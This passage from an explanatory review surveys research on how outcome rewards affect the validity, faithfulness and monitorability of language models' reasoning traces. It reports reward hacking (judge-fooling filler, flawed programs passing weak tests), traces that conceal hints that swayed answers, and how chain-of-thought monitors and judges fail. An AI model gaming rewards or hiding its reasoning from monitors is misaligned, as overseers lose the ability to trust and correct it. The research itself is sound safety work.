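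A trace can also become harder to check without containing more false statements. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes models that got better at manipulating matrices while their traces shrank to general plans with no intermediate results.

Rewards affect validity most directly when the steps are themselves the answer, as in a proof. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training, but a program can check a proof written in a formal language. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write in Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier checks whether code meets its specification. The average reward on validation problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, then fell to 0.539 by the end of training. The reward on training problems reached 0.752.

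A sound verifier doesn't give full credit to an invalid proof, so a model can't earn full credit the way a student can get 1/4 by crossing out the sixes in 16/64. However, the reward in this experiment also gave partial credit for intermediate stages, so a score of 0.581 doesn't mean that 58.1% of the programs passed verification. The paper treats exploitation of the partial credit as a possibility to investigate.

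## Do solutions in ordinary language become sound, or only right?

A program can replay a maze search or check a formal proof, but most traces mix ordinary prose with algebra, so someone has to read them to find out whether the steps are valid. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained language models on GSM8K with several kinds of feedback, then had human annotators look for reasoning errors in solutions that reached the right answer.

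The kind of feedback made little difference to the answers. Uesato and colleagues report that a model that saw a few worked examples and then learned from final-answer rewards got 23.5% of the questions wrong, while one that imitated full solutions got 22.3% wrong. The kind of feedback mattered much more for the steps. In the best earlier result, 14.0% of solutions with right answers contained a reasoning error, and the new models reduced this to 3.4%. He (2022), who summarized the work for the AI news site Synced, attributes the drop to feedback on the steps. The lowest error rate for answers fell much less, from 16.8% to just under 13%.

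A later study, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, found that feedback on steps could also improve the answers, though OpenAI left open whether this would hold outside mathematics. Developers of reasoning models have since mostly rewarded answers alone, as DeepSeek did with R1. Reasoning traces have grown to thousands of tokens, which makes them very expensive for people to check, so most researchers now use a language model as the judge.

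### Right answer and sound trace

Wen and colleagues, whose theorem predicts that outcome rewards favor sound traces on average, tested the prediction on real solutions. They used CoT-Pass@K, which requires at least one of K attempts to have both a right answer and a sound chain of thought (CoT), another name for a trace. Ordinary Pass@K requires only one right answer.

To estimate the two, they sample G responses to a question, of which C have the right answer and D have the right answer and a sound trace. The chance that K responses picked at random include a success is

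Pass@K = 1 − (ways to pick K of the G − C wrong responses) ÷ (ways to pick K of all G)

CoT-Pass@K is calculated like Pass@K, but it counts only the right answers reached by sound reasoning (D) instead of all right answers (C). If four of eight responses have right answers and one of those four has sound reasoning, Pass@2 is 1 − 6/28, or 79%, and CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 21/28, or 25%.

The difference can be large when K is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would get the right answer at least once on about 64% of the questions.

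Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO. The base model catches up on ordinary Pass@K as K grows and can overtake the trained model, but the trained model stays clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap is especially wide on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended, so the model couldn't have memorized the answers.

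The other three tests gave weaker results. On MATH-500 and AMC23, two sets of competition problems, the base model already produced sound solutions within a few attempts, which left little to improve. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, reinforcement learning brought no improvement. Wen and colleagues suspect that the training problems, which were all mathematics with whole-number answers, did not match Minerva's.

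One of the base model's solutions shows how far a trace can go wrong and still end correctly. The problem colors each corner of an octagon red or blue at random and asks for the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place that was red. The model counted the suitable colorings by number of blue corners:

| Blue corners | Model's count | Correct count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
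| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 20 | 28 |
| 3 | 40 | 56 |
| 4 | 46 | 22 |
| Total (of 256) | 115 | 115 |

With two blue corners, at most three of the eight rotations put a blue corner where a blue corner was before, so all 28 colorings qualify. The model wrongly excluded eight of them because the blue corners were adjacent. It also wrongly excluded 16 colorings with three blue corners and wrongly included 24 with four, so the errors cancel.

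In another problem, about a tetrahedron, the model set up a matrix of squared edge lengths with two lengths swapped, and never evaluated it. It then wrote "After calculating the values" and gave the correct answer, 104. The problem comes from the 2024 exam, so the model may have remembered the answer.

### How the traces changed during training

Wen and colleagues also repeated the reinforcement learning themselves to examine the traces during training. Their run reached about 44% accuracy, below the 50% that the method's developers reported.

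On the training questions, the share of right answers that had sound traces rose from the first steps onward. CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 improved noticeably within 20 steps of 16 model updates each. So the improvement extended to questions outside the training set, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

Accuracy improved faster than soundness, however. On hard questions, which the base model had failed in all 64 attempts, the share of right answers grew faster than the share of those answers with sound traces. After 180 training steps, the model got almost all the easier questions right, but a substantial share of its right answers still contained flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues say that traces improve slowly and call for new methods to speed this up.

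This is evidence of step repair, but the model's faults came from general pretraining, not from imitating a teacher. In pretraining it had presumably seen many methods for the same kind of problem. A student that has copied one teacher's invalid method thousands of times may find the valid one less often.

### Can a model judge reasoning?

All of these results depend on the judge, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that itself learned to reason by imitating an updated version of R1. If R1's reasoning traces contain faulty steps that still lead to the right answer, the judge may have learned to accept the same faults.

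Wen and colleagues had the verifier check each trace three times. They report results under three rules, which accept a trace if at least one check, most checks or all checks approve it. They also read some of the hardest cases themselves and found that at least one rule always gave the correct verdict. This is a weak guarantee, because when the checks disagree, the first rule accepts the trace and the last rejects it, so one of them must be right. All three rules can be wrong only if all three checks make the same mistake.

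A large K also increases the effect of the judge's mistakes. Suppose the base model reaches the right answer to a question 30 times in 1,024 attempts, always through flawed reasoning, and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of flawed traces. The chance that it accepts at least one of the 30 is 79%, and the question would then count as soundly solved. Requiring three approvals of a trace would cut that chance to less than 1% if the checks were independent, but a model that misses an error once will often miss it again. Such mistakes would mostly raise the base model's score, since it reaches more right answers through flawed reasoning, so they can't easily explain why it fell behind.

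The judge could also be rejecting some valid but terse solutions from the base model, which could explain part of the gap. Its instructions list missing steps and incomplete justification as errors. A base model often writes briefly, while reinforcement learning tends to lengthen traces.

The rise during training could also have occurred because the judge missed more flaws as the model improved. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic rewards, cites a verifier that worked without reference answers. It correctly rejected 68% of the wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. If a judge of reasoning weakened as much, the measured share of sound traces would rise even if the reasoning didn't improve. For example, if 40 of every 100 right answers had flawed traces, the judge would pass 73 traces at first (the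 60 sound ones and 13 flawed ones) and 93 later. The effect was probably smaller for Wen and colleagues, whose model changed less during training than the gap between those weak and strong models, but they didn't measure it.

Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading models made such similar mistakes that their verdicts were worth about two independent votes. Judges can also err in different directions. The survey finds that models checking final answers tend to accept too many answers, whereas Ding and colleagues found that many models looking for faulty steps flag harmless details.

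Wen and colleagues used their judge only for measurement, so training did not reward their model for fooling it. Judges can fail far worse when they supply the rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against a judge that overrated phrases that introduce reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

### Two dozen questions, read by hand

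Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that base models solve more questions than their trained counterparts when both get enough attempts. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. To check whether these extra successes were lucky guesses, the researchers read traces themselves, which avoided the problem of judges.

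The researchers chose the hardest questions each model could solve, those with an accuracy above zero but below 5%, and read every trace with a right answer. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound trace for 24 of its 25 such questions, and the model trained with reinforcement learning did so for 23 of its 25. On AIME 2024, the base model did so for five of six questions, not counting one where it skipped too many steps to judge, and the trained model for four of six.

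Much of this is compatible with Wen and colleagues' results. If a model answers a question correctly in 30 of 1,000 attempts, Yue and colleagues count the question as soundly solved even if only one of those 30 traces is sound. Reinforcement learning could then improve the model's reasoning a lot by making the sound trace more common.

At the largest values of K, the two results are harder to reconcile. If the base model finds a sound trace for nearly every hard question it solves, its CoT-Pass@K should come close to its ordinary Pass@K after a thousand attempts, and on AIME it should catch up with the trained model. Wen and colleagues found that it didn't. Human readers may have accepted traces that the model judge would reject, and six questions are too few to be conclusive. The hand checks also don't show that reinforcement learning made the reasoning worse, because each model's hard questions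 were different.

Yue and colleagues also tested models that began as distilled students of R1, such as a 14-billion-parameter model that other developers had trained further on programming problems. But they report hand checks only for base models and for models trained directly from them. None of the studies reported here examines a distilled student's steps before and after outcome-based reinforcement learning on problems in ordinary language. Doing so would require annotators to mark the faults in a sample of right-answer traces from before and after that training, and to look for the same faults in the teacher's traces.

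### A steady share of flawed answers

Ding and colleagues call a response a "flawed positive" if it has a right answer but at least one logically invalid step. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with outcome rewards and used Qwen3-32B to check for such steps throughout training. Accuracy rose steadily, but flawed positives remained at around 30% of the right answers.

When the share of correct answers that come from flawed solutions stays constant, flawed solutions that reach the right answer become more common along with sound ones. If accuracy triples from 20% to 60%, for example, sound solutions increase from 14% to 42% of all attempts, and flawed solutions with correct answers increase from 6% to 18%. Similarly, the ratio of sound to answer-preserving traces stays the same in the later rounds of the three-kind example.

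Wen and colleagues, by contrast, saw the sound share rise. The two groups used different models and judges, but they also calculated different averages. Wen and colleagues worked out the share for each question and then averaged over questions. A share taken over all right answers together can stay level while every question improves, because training adds right answers to hard questions, where flaws are more common. Here is an invented example with 100 attempts at each of two questions:

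| Flawed positives among right answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 15 of 50 (30%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Hard question | 1 of 2 (50%) | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| Both together | 16 of 52 (31%) | 41 of 140 (29%) |

Ding and colleagues' definition may also exaggerate the problem, because it covers any response with an invalid step, which would include a mistake that the model later corrects. They suggest treating some long self-corrected solutions as a kind of flawed positive once the model can solve the problem directly.

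They then had Qwen3-32B flag flawed positives during training and rewarded them the same as wrong answers. The model being trained improved more slowly at first, but eventually scored higher on AIME 2024 than with ordinary outcome rewards. Ding and colleagues conclude that flawed positives are useful early on, when the model can rarely produce a sound solution, and harmful later. This makes sense if a flawed solution to a hard problem still contains several good ideas, and rewarding it teaches the model more than rewarding nothing.

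Their method, FAPO, builds this change of role into the reward. A sound right answer earns 1, a flawed positive 0 and a wrong answer −1. Under GRPO, a flawed positive then gets a positive advantage when wrong answers outnumber sound ones and a negative advantage when sound ones outnumber wrong answers. For groups of eight, the advantages are:

| Group | Sound | Flawed positive | Wrong | Flawed positive under ordinary rewards |
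|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 | +1.29 |
| 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 | +0.38 |

The size of the penalty determines when a flawed positive's advantage changes sign. If a flawed positive loses λ from its reward of 1, the change happens when the ratio of sound to wrong responses reaches 2/λ − 1. Ding and colleagues set λ to 1, so the sign changes when the two are equally common. With a λ of 0.5, it would not change until sound responses were three times as common as wrong ones.

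Running a 32-billion-parameter judge on every response is slow, so they trained a 4-billion-parameter one. They rewarded it for classifying responses correctly and, on flawed positives, for how close it came to locating the first error. Without the second part, it could have earned rewards by guessing "flawed" without finding an error. The small judge did better on their tests than Qwen3-32B, which had labeled its training data, and it added less than 20% to the training time.

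Models trained with FAPO produced a much lower share of flawed positives and scored higher on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a science test, without writing longer responses. Qwen3-32B measured the share of flawed positives, so a model could have improved on this measure partly by avoiding whatever Qwen3-32B tends to flag, without reasoning better. Ding and colleagues also checked responses by hand and report an improvement there.

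Another reward, which gave credit for the proportion of steps before the first error, had a worse effect. The model learned to write down only the steps it was likely to get right and skip the rest. Its traces had fewer visible errors but larger gaps in the argument, and the model soon stopped improving.

### Wrong programs that pass their tests

Yue and colleagues consider lucky successes less of a problem in programming than in mathematics, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance. But a wrong program can pass if the tests are too weak. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured what models learn from such tests. The program here is the answer rather than the trace, but as with crossing out digits, faulty work earns the full reward.

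The experiment used MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which has about 105 additional tests per task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO for 400 steps on 250 tasks. One version got its rewards from the original tests and the other from the additional ones. Zhang ran each version five times and kept everything else the same. Zhang also specified the main comparisons in advance, which left less room to choose a favorable analysis afterward.

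The model was rewarded for 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. Some of these programs were acceptable, because the additional tests can also be wrong, for example by using inputs that the task rules out. Zhang classified all 2,821 under written rules and found that 1,342, or 47.57%, were actually wrong. This analysis was exploratory, and many of the wrong programs came from the same tasks, so the uncertainty is wide, from about 36% to 61%. The share had fallen from 69% to 60% to 47.57% as each revision of the rules accepted more programs. The shares for two other small models were 45% and 63%.

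The wrong programs came mostly from tasks that Zhang could identify before training, because some of the untrained model's programs for those tasks passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. On these tasks, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

The share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. Of the 11 persistent errors Zhang examined, nine were at least as common among the untrained models' wrong programs that passed the weak tests as they were after training. The most frequent source of errors yielded 55 wrong programs, all different, so the model was not repeating one trick. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected errors the model already made and did not introduce new ones.

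That is what we would expect when right and wrong programs earn equal rewards. But in about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false success, so training reinforced only programs that failed the additional tests. Over a longer run, this could make the errors more common. When two methods earn equal rewards, the more frequent one also tends to take over, which could have the same effect. Zhang saw no sign of either in 400 steps.

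The weak tests also did little damage to general ability. The model trained on them earned 8.37 points more reward during training than the other version, but scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks. With 95% confidence, that gap is no more than about 0.75 points. On new tasks that also had weak tests, the gap was 1.60 points, but five tasks accounted for most of it.

If a student has imitated a faulty teacher, the "errors the model already made" would include the teacher's errors. If Zhang's finding carries over, outcome rewards would preserve the inherited errors that pass the check and add few new ones. This is only a conjecture, because the models in this experiment were small and had not imitated reasoning traces.

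Zhang also had two leading models judge programs. They were weak at spotting their own wrong programs that had passed the MBPP tests, and even the best judge did far worse on these than on a weaker model's mistakes. The result is tentative because it covers only two models, but it fits the concern that judges miss more errors as the models they check get better.

### False statements in factual questions

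A trace can also contain false facts. Suppose someone asks whether the directors of two films were born in the same country. If the model writes that both were born in France when both were born in Italy, it will still correctly answer "yes" and earn the full outcome reward.

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) argue that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes false statements more common. They tested reasoning models and comparable ordinary models on three sets of factual questions. The table gives the percentage of truthful or correct responses.

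| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 | 36.7 | 12.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8.8 | 14.6 | 4.6 |

These scores don't isolate the effect of outcome rewards, since R1's training also included imitation and the two distilled models had only imitated R1's output. The distilled models lost more than R1 did, so if the comparison is fair, imitation is the more likely cause of their losses.

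The lowest scores also look suspicious. HaluEval-QA asks a model to choose the factual answer from two candidates, so guessing would give 50%. A score of 11.6% suggests that many responses failed for some reason other than a wrong choice, such as not stating a choice in the expected form.

Li and Ng also took 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and R1 had answered incorrectly, and sorted R1's mistakes by hand. Most came from incorrect reasoning steps. Because the sample includes only wrong answers, which outcome rewards can penalize, it doesn't show how often R1 gives the right answer after a false statement.

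In a theoretical analysis, Li and Ng blame the outcome reward itself, which makes updates unstable when right answers are rare and gives no signal once a model is certain of a wrong answer.

Their remedy, FSPO, checks the reasoning sentence by sentence. Each factual question comes with passages from Wikipedia, and a separate model decides whether the passages support a sentence (+1), contradict it (−1) or do neither (0). The average of these scores is added to the usual reward of 1 for a right answer. FSPO also changes the advantages within a response:

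- In a response with a positive advantage, the tokens of a contradicted sentence get a negative one.
- In a response with a negative advantage, the tokens of a supported sentence get a positive one.

In the example of the two directors, this training would discourage the sentence about France even if the response as a whole did well, whereas ordinary GRPO would reinforce that sentence along with the rest of the response.

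Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with FSPO on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. Its score rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA, and from 35.7% to 75.5% on MATH-500. Any reinforcement learning would have produced some of that gain, so the comparison with plain GRPO on the same data is more informative. FSPO scored higher than GRPO on both HaluEval-QA and MATH-500 throughout training, and its reasoning steps got higher factuality scores at about the same length.

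Doubling the factual questions from 1,000 to 2,000 improved the HaluEval-QA score, but adding more brought no clear benefit, and using 8,000 lowered the MATH-500 score. The sentence check also needs a passage to compare each statement with. The mathematics problems had no such passages, so the model trained on them with ordinary answer rewards.

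## Does the answer come to depend on the written steps?

Even a valid trace may play no part in the answer, because the model can work directly from the question. A student trained on enough multiplication may get 1,200 directly from "48 × 25", regardless of the steps it writes. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, call this a shortcut from the prompt to the answer. They argue that a faithful trace must meet three conditions: it contains enough information to determine the answer, it includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and changing it changes the answer. The line 960 + 240 = 1,200 meets the first condition even if the student doesn't use it to get the answer.

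### Faults that cost nothing

An outcome reward can't steadily discourage a fault in a trace that the student doesn't use to reach its answer. GRPO compares responses to the same question, which differ only in the tokens the student sampled. Suppose the student answers 48 × 25 correctly 90% of the time whatever it writes in the trace, and 30% of its traces contain the false line 48 × 5 = 340. Traces with and without that line both receive an average reward of 0.9, so both have an expected advantage of zero. The line may still become more or less common by chance, or because of what the model learns from other questions. In an extreme case, Valmeekam and colleagues' students solved one maze while describing a search of another.

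The more often the student's answer comes from its trace, the more a fault in the trace lowers its chance of being right. In an invented example, a student is right 60% of the time when it ignores its trace, 95% when it follows a sound one and 5% when it follows a faulty one. If it follows the trace in one attempt out of ten, it is right 63.5% of the time with sound traces and 54.5% with faulty ones. If it follows the trace in nine attempts out of ten, it is right 91.5% of the time with sound traces and 10.5% with faulty ones. This effect is limited to faults that lead to a wrong answer when the student follows them.

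### Two scores for a trace

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues measure how reinforcement learning changes a model's use of its trace. Their score for this, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), shows how much the answer's probability changes as the trace gets shorter. They keep only the first k tokens of a trace, force the model to answer, and record pₖ, the probability it gives to the answer it reached after the full trace. They compare this with p, the probability of the same answer after the full trace, and average over every possible cut:

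CIR = average over k of JS(pₖ, p)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 1 when one probability is 0 and the other is 1. If the answer has a probability of 0.1 throughout the first half of the trace and 0.9 after that, the divergence is 0.53 in the first half and 0 in the second, so CIR is about 0.27. If the probability is 0.9 from the start, CIR is 0. CIR is therefore higher for traces that reach their conclusion late. If the probability rose from 0.1 to 0.9 a tenth of the way through and the rest of the trace was checking, CIR would be only about 0.05, even if the answer depended completely on the trace.

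Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader could recover the answer from the trace alone. The researchers delete the answer from the trace, then ask GPT-4o-mini to infer the model's answer, once with the question and once without it. SR is the share of traces for which it gives the same answer both times. A high score doesn't guarantee that the traces include every necessary step, but a score near zero means they are too vague to check. Using GPT-4.1-mini instead gave nearly the same scores.

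Neither score depends on whether the steps are valid, so a student that actually gets its answers by crossing out digits could do well on both.

### What rewards did on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues used GRPO with an outcome reward to train Qwen2.5-3B on each of 40 puzzle tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of problems with automatic checks. The model could follow instructions but had not been specially trained to write a trace before its answer. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks CIR ended below 0.1, which suggests that the model's answer was largely fixed before it wrote anything.

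Some traces came to contain almost no reasoning. On a small sudoku, the model restated the rules and said it would deduce the missing numbers, but never did. On a number puzzle called futoshiki, a Llama model with the same training wrote only "reasoning process here", which it had copied from its instructions.

The model evidently didn't need these traces. The researchers also trained copies to answer without writing a trace. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, these copies were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than the ones that wrote traces. On tasks where at least one score ended high, writing a trace raised accuracy by 18 points.

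Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. They also rose on the hardest problems from the MATH benchmark, where training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Higher scores don't guarantee valid steps, however. One problem in that training was to find the area of the region above y = |x| and below y = 3 − |x|, which is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5). In a trace from the end of training, the model instead calculates the area of a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) as ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. The square's area is also 4.5, so the trace gets the full reward.

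The other models gave mixed results. Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters ended with low scores on most tasks. The 7-billion-parameter version still had a CIR near zero on some tasks, but its SR generally rose.

Across the 40 tasks, the rank correlation between starting and final values was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. This suggests that reinforcement learning tends to preserve the kind of trace it starts with. Differences between the tasks could also explain some of the correlation, since a puzzle that is hard to solve without written steps would favor useful traces both before and after training.

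### Imitating a few good traces

In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues changed only the model's starting point. They took eight puzzles on which both scores had ended near zero and had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write solutions as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned their model on these solutions, without the final answers, and then applied the usual outcome rewards. The table gives approximate final scores.

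| Traces imitated | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Without imitation, CIR started at about 0.1 and SR at about 0.2, and both fell during reinforcement learning. After imitation, reinforcement learning with the same rewards and puzzles raised both. Accuracy stalled at about 30% without imitation but reached roughly 50% to 63% when the model first imitated the larger sets of traces. The written steps also became more specific after imitation. In a puzzle that applies a series of operations to a matrix, the model wrote out the matrix after each operation instead of describing a general plan.

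### Rewarding the trace for being useful

The researchers could also raise both scores without a teacher, by adding one of them to the reward:

reward = answer score + weight × CIR (or SR)

A weight of 1 worked best. Rewarding either score generally raised the other too. Final accuracy was about the same as with outcome rewards alone, although it rose more slowly at first. A model could raise its SR by repeating the question in its trace, so Yu and colleagues also used a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained.

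Unlike process rewards, these rewards still don't check the steps. In one trace, a model trained with the CIR reward works on a problem about swapping digits to make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It fills two short lists with numbers such as 992 and 210, without deriving them, and concludes that the answer is 557. That answer is impossible for a string of about 20 digits, but the trace may well have influenced it.

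Jia and colleagues keep the reward the same but change how the model learns from it. In one version, the answer tokens have no access to the prompt during training updates, so the model has to learn to get the answer from its trace. They report that their methods made shortcuts more visible in the traces, including on programming tasks where a model could pass the tests by memorizing the expected outputs.

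### What this suggests about inherited faults

The students in these experiments didn't imitate deliberately faulty traces, so applying the results to faults learned by imitation is an inference. The eight-puzzle experiment suggests that students learn good habits as well as bad ones from their teachers, and that rewards can build on the good ones. A teacher that makes occasional mistakes might still do more good than harm if it gets the student to work through problems in writing, because the student's answers would then depend on its written steps, and faults that made an answer wrong would lower its reward.

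But the student can also avoid that problem by no longer relying on the trace. Which of the two it learns probably depends on how well it can answer without written steps. On the eight puzzles, the model that wrote vague traces scored no higher than 30%, so it had much to gain from useful ones. On Valmeekam and colleagues' mazes with several routes, students that had imitated irrelevant traces gave far better answers at the start of reinforcement learning than those that had imitated correct searches.

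A direct test would be to insert a known error into some of o3-mini's traces, train a student to imitate them, and track CIR and the frequency of the error during reinforcement learning. If the error became rarer while CIR stayed high, the student would have repaired the step, whereas a fall in CIR while the error remained would mean the student had learned to ignore the step.

### Influences that the trace leaves out

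Even if the answer depends on the trace, the trace can omit other things that affected the answer. Researchers often test for this by adding a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. They take the cases where the model switches to C and count how often the hint appears in the trace as a reason for the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models that used a hint disclosed it in their written reasoning. According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), the disclosure rate was as low as 25% for Claude and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, and outcome-based reinforcement learning raised it only modestly before it leveled off.

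In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that R1 described a hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. R1 had both imitated traces and learned from rewards, so the comparison doesn't show which stage was responsible. The rates also depend heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* cites a test with logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Using a helpful hint without mentioning it resembles an answer-preserving fault, because the answer is right and an outcome reward doesn't penalize the omission.

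Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, measured disclosure and dependence separately on multiple-choice questions. They asked each model for an answer before it wrote a trace and checked whether the answer changed afterward. Distilled students of R1 changed their answers 65% of the time, compared with 24% for models trained with reinforcement learning and 25% for ordinary instruction-following models. This might mean that imitation makes a student rely on its trace and that later rewards reduce this reliance, but the models also differed in size and other training. The distilled students were also less certain before writing the trace, so their answers were more likely to change.

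In some distilled students, traces that never mentioned the hint still moved the model toward the hinted answer as it wrote. In models trained with reinforcement learning, confidence in the hinted answer was usually high from the start, so the trace may have had little effect on the answer even when it openly acknowledged the hint. Disclosing the hint helps people who read the trace, but the trace's influence on the answer matters more for removing faults, because the reward changes only when the answer does.

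A result from Jia and colleagues may reflect the same difference. Among answers that a hint had changed, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time, and a 14-billion-parameter distilled student of R1 did so only 54.3% of the time. Yet hiding the trace from the model changed Qwen's answers less than the student's. Jia and colleagues conclude that hiding the trace is an unreliable test of faithfulness. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' findings suggest the result could also mean that the student relied more on its trace while disclosing less. But a test of how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token gave the opposite ranking, so it is unclear which model relied more on its trace.

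### Measurements during reinforcement learning

Following one model through training gives better evidence about rewards than comparing finished models. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) took two models that had already learned from long traces, R1's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled student and Qwen3-4B, and trained them with rewards for right answers and correct format. During training, another model read their traces and judged whether a hint or other change to the prompt had affected the answer. The score is the share of affected answers this monitor correctly identifies multiplied by the share of unaffected answers it correctly identifies, so 80% and 70% give 0.56. The table shows changes in the score, averaged over both models.

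| Training questions | Largest gain in first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four | 0.15 | 0.09 |

This matches the early rise and plateau that Chen, Benton and colleagues found. The method may exaggerate the pattern, though, because it calculates the early gain from the best result in the first 300 steps. Random variation alone would tend to make that gain positive, and later results have to beat the best early result to count as a further gain.

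The traces became easier to monitor, but there was no clear evidence that the answers relied on them more. Higher monitoring scores went with less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, while attention from the answer to the trace tended to be lower. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, and it is only a rough guide to what affects the output. Xiong and colleagues warn that a trace could look faithful but be a rationalization. They also edited the conclusions of traces to see whether the answers changed to match. In Qwen3-4B, results on this test generally rose and fell with the monitoring score, but in the distilled student the relationship varied by subject.

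Training on hard questions helped least. The distilled student's monitoring score averaged 0.21 after 400 steps on questions it rarely solved, compared with 0.39 after training on easy ones.

The open Olmo 3 models can be compared across training stages. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Think model first imitated about 2.3 million traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then learned from preferences between pairs of responses, and finally trained with reinforcement learning. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested the 32-billion-parameter model at each stage on 100 questions. After imitation, the model followed hints most often but concealed them least. The preference stage increased concealment, and reinforcement learning made the model follow hints less often but did not reduce concealment.

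*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more favorable to reinforcement learning. It measures how much a model's explanations help predict its behavior, and finds that Olmo 3's explanations became more helpful throughout its later training. The 32-billion-parameter Think model scored highest, at 34.3%, after additional reinforcement learning. The two results are compatible, because an explanation can help predict a model's usual behavior even if it doesn't mention an unusual hint.

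*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that models that work with images generally became less faithful as reinforcement learning made them more accurate. Giving credit only when the answer was right and the trace was consistent with it didn't reliably solve the problem, because training could collapse onto shortcuts. Yu and colleagues got more encouraging results by adding CIR or SR to the reward.

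### Shorter traces in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, a commercial model, is also substantially harder to monitor through its traces than earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap arises because Astra writes shorter traces that often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs, and more of its traces are empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closes when Astra writes longer traces, but on some health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifts Astra's answers while the trace gives reasons that appear independent of it. Astra's final answers to these questions mention the patient's opinion more often than Sol's do.

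Astra can also do many more tasks without a reasoning trace than earlier models could. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that it may now complete tasks about ten times as long this way. Astra became better at controlling what its traces contain during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI found that this change correlated with the ability to work without a trace. OpenAI is fairly confident that its grading of responses put no significant direct pressure on the traces, but it is still investigating the cause.

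Astra and Sol differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that outcome rewards made the traces less informative. But if a model can solve more problems without writing out steps, errors in its traces will cause fewer wrong answers, and outcome rewards will do less to remove those errors.

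## What repairs the steps that outcome rewards leave faulty?

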